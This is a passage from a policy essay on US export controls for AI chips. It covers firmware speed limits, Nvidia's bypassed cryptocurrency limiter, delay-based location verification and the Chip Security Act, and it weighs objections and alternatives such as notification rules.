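By TPP, the L40S is only slightly faster than the RTX 4090, but it is more than twice as fast in the mode used for much training, because Nvidia runs this mode at half speed on its gaming cards. This limit doesn't lower the RTX 4090's TPP, which doesn't count a chip's slower modes. To reward technical limits without waiting for new inventions, BIS could start by scoring chips in the modes that developers use for training. That would also give manufacturers a reason to slow down only those modes and leave a faster one for engineers to exploit, much as DeepSeek's engineers worked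 around the H800's slow links.

The three kinds of limit aren't equally durable. Nvidia's RTX 3090, released in 2020, had a connector for linking two cards. The RTX 4090 has none, and an owner can't add one by downloading software. Memory limits are less secure, since Chinese workshops already fit larger memory chips to gaming cards, though they have to do it card by card. A speed limit set in firmware or driver software costs the manufacturer least but is the most vulnerable, because one successful attack may work on every copy of the product.

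### The cryptocurrency limiter

Nvidia tried such a limit in 2021. Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many gaming cards that gamers couldn't get them. In February, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half, and in May it extended the limiter to new units of several faster cards. It sold miners a separate line of products. Nvidia claimed that users couldn't remove the limit because the driver, the firmware and the chip checked one another.

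Within weeks of the first launch, Nvidia mistakenly published a test driver that removed the limit. It withdrew the driver, but people had already made copies. Outside programmers recovered part of the lost speed on the later cards that summer, and by May 2022 mining software could restore all of it. Ethereum ended mining that September, so the limiter had partly worked for most of the time it was needed.

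The person who broke the limit needed skill, but everyone else needed only a download, so unlocking each card took almost no effort. A limit on AI use would face better-funded opponents than a limit on mining. The limiter also had to infer a program's purpose from its behaviour. A fixed set doesn't, because it restricts connections regardless of what the chips are calculating. The mistaken release shows why Petrie's design needs chips that reject older firmware, since a manufacturer can't otherwise reverse such an error.

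### Tracking a chip instead of limiting it

Location verification does not limit a chip's performance. The owner can use the chip to train any model, in a cluster of any size, as long as they can show where the chip is.

The leading method for verifying a chip's location measures delay. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, it relies on trusted "landmark servers" at known places. A server sends the chip a message and times how long the chip takes to return a signed answer. No signal covers more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the answer within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 750 kilometres. An answer from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip seem farther away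 by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem nearer as long as the chip's key stays secret.

Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Nvidia has since built its own version. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes optional software that data centres install themselves, which measures delays to Nvidia-run servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, and was looking at ways to support older ones.

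On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI. It now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. If all of them were B200s, they would equal about 230,000 H100s, or roughly 1 per cent of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalties apply.

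Location tracking addresses diversion but does nothing about lawful gaps in the rules. A Malaysian data centre that rents chips to a Chinese company passes every location check, because the chips are where they should be. Tracking also detects diversion only after a chip has been moved.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering whether to make this kind of check compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a matching House bill. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the first version would have given exporters 180 days to fit location verification and required them to tell the Commerce Department about any chip that had been diverted or tampered with. An amendment filed that August with the House Rules Committee (2025) extended the deadline to a year.

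Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the Chip Security Act advanced in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records a committee vote of 42 to 0.

In June Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a revised text for the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department would have 210 days to study the options and report to Congress, and a year to issue a final rule. From then on, covered chips sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be any of the following:

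- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic statements from an American-headquartered company, or another that the department trusts, that it still controls all the chips
- delay-based checks through a landmark server
- anything else that shows with significant confidence that the chips haven't been diverted

So a law widely described as a tracking mandate could produce no electronic tracking. On the first option, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, rightly points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand, so inspections should be random or at short notice. The duty has also softened since the March version, which Rehman quotes. It then applied "to the maximum extent practicable", but in June it applied only as far as the department's own recommendations went.

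The bill covers items on the control list, including those under ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090, and "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", but it excludes CPUs, network switches and any chip "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". High-end gaming cards are therefore exempt. Unlike Note 2, the bill sets no TPP ceiling for gaming cards, so even the exporter of an RTX 5090 wouldn't have to verify where it goes. The 2025 text published by the House Select Committee on China defined covered chips by their control-list numbers, which would apparently have included the RTX 4090 and 5090.

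Another clause excludes items not designed or marketed for the narrower category of "artificial intelligence datacenter use", so a manufacturer could argue that a server card sold for video or graphics falls outside the duty even though it is a data-centre product. The H20's status is also unclear, because the chip isn't in 3A090 but could count as "substantially similar".

As of early December, the bill isn't law. The House passed its defence bill in July while the Senate's version stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). Huizenga's offer of the amendment doesn't show that the House adopted it. That month, Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) relayed a report that Senate leaders would include the Chip Security Act in a package of changes to their version. On 3 December the Senate Banking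 chairman, Tim Scott, backed adding the chip bills to the final defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. One advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) gives up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of them pass. The negotiators may still change the text.

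Nvidia has also changed its position. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he conceded to senators that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Resale through several companies does make chips hard to track, and location checks are meant to solve that problem.

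### Objections and replies

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give attackers a new way into systems that depend on the chips. Security specialists cited by TRT World reply that engineers can build location checks without compromising the chip or its customers' data. Both could be right, depending on what the feature can do. A licensing system that can switch off a hospital's servers is a much larger target than a program that answers a timing message, because anyone who steals the signing key or blocks renewals gains power over every chip at once.

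Foreign buyers may distrust the chips even if they are secure. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which Nvidia denies having. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compares the bill with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after which foreign manufacturers advertised satellites without American parts. It also reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

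The satellite precedent is a real warning, but the Huawei figures show little about location checks, because the checks weren't compulsory at the time and the figures concern a market that both governments restrict. In the markets where trust matters most, such as the Gulf and Southeast Asia, buyers may have to choose between a tracked chip and no chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that without verification BIS must choose between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling. The June text would have the Commerce Department recommend easier export terms for chips with these mechanisms, but it doesn't guarantee those terms. Technology companies have also signed a letter rejecting the claim that the bill would hurt sales abroad, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

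Someone who has paid $30,000 for a chip may also resent a condition that lets its maker or a foreign government decide whether it runs. Buyers do accept some control of this kind. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, cites the iPhone, whose hardware is meant to block apps from outside Apple's store. But a phone owner can switch brands more easily than a cloud company can replace a data centre.

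Huizenga's text addresses part of this complaint. It doesn't direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (making a chip stop working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to chips for location checks. This is weaker than a ban on such requirements, because the same clause leaves the department's other export powers intact. The department could also require "enhanced" mechanisms after further studies, beginning two years after the law takes effect. Foster plans to go further next year with a bill requiring advanced processors to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That would put something like RAND's licensing idea into legislation. Foster is a Democrat, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that his party will control both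 chambers from January.

Industry is also concerned about cost and feasibility. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. Infobae also cites a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, that found delay-based checks were the cheapest option. MIT Technology Review, whose reporting Infobae relays, describes them as the hardest to evade. With software on 100,000 GPUs, it is difficult to argue that the requirements are infeasible for Nvidia's newer products, though smaller chipmakers may have a better case.

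Gamers and people with ordinary computers would pay nothing directly under the June text. A foreign hospital with one AI server might pay more per chip than a cloud company if it had to arrange an audit, because an inspector's visit costs about the same for eight chips as for eighty. Software checks would put small buyers at less of a disadvantage.

### Notification and review

Governments can also oversee chips with paperwork and visits. CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* describes the traditional method as checks before a licence and inspections afterwards, and contrasts it with newer technology that could track exports or restrict them to authorised users. NAC is a traditional method, since BIS reviews a notice before the chip is exported. These methods need no new hardware, and BIS can change a form in weeks, while chip designers need years to add a circuit.

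A fixed set would also apply only to new chips. If the world's AI computing power keeps doubling every nine months, chips sold before the change would still provide half of it nine months later and an eighth after 27 months. Their share would fall quickly by the standards of most regulation, but the older chips would remain available to anyone who wanted to avoid the limit. Location software can work on some of them, if they have the right security features and their owners install it.

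Notification records only one sale, and the chip may be resold the following week. BIS also has few inspectors to check what exporters report. A technical limit stays with the chip through every resale, including to a buyer who would have lied on the form. Combining these measures is practical for data-centre chips, which are expensive and relatively few. A notice identifies the buyer, software confirms the location, and inspectors visit sites where chips stop responding to location checks.

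The Chip Security Act would leave out gaming cards, a fixed set suits them badly, and offline licensing would require millions of owners to renew their licences. Notification already works for gaming cards above a TPP of 4,800, and BIS could extend it to bulk orders of slower ones. For example, if sellers had to report any order of more than 1,000 RTX 5090Ds, BIS would learn of purchases equivalent to about 300 H100s, while a gamer buying one card would have no forms to fill in. A buyer could avoid reporting by splitting the order among many shops, but would then have to find hundreds of sellers and pay retail prices.
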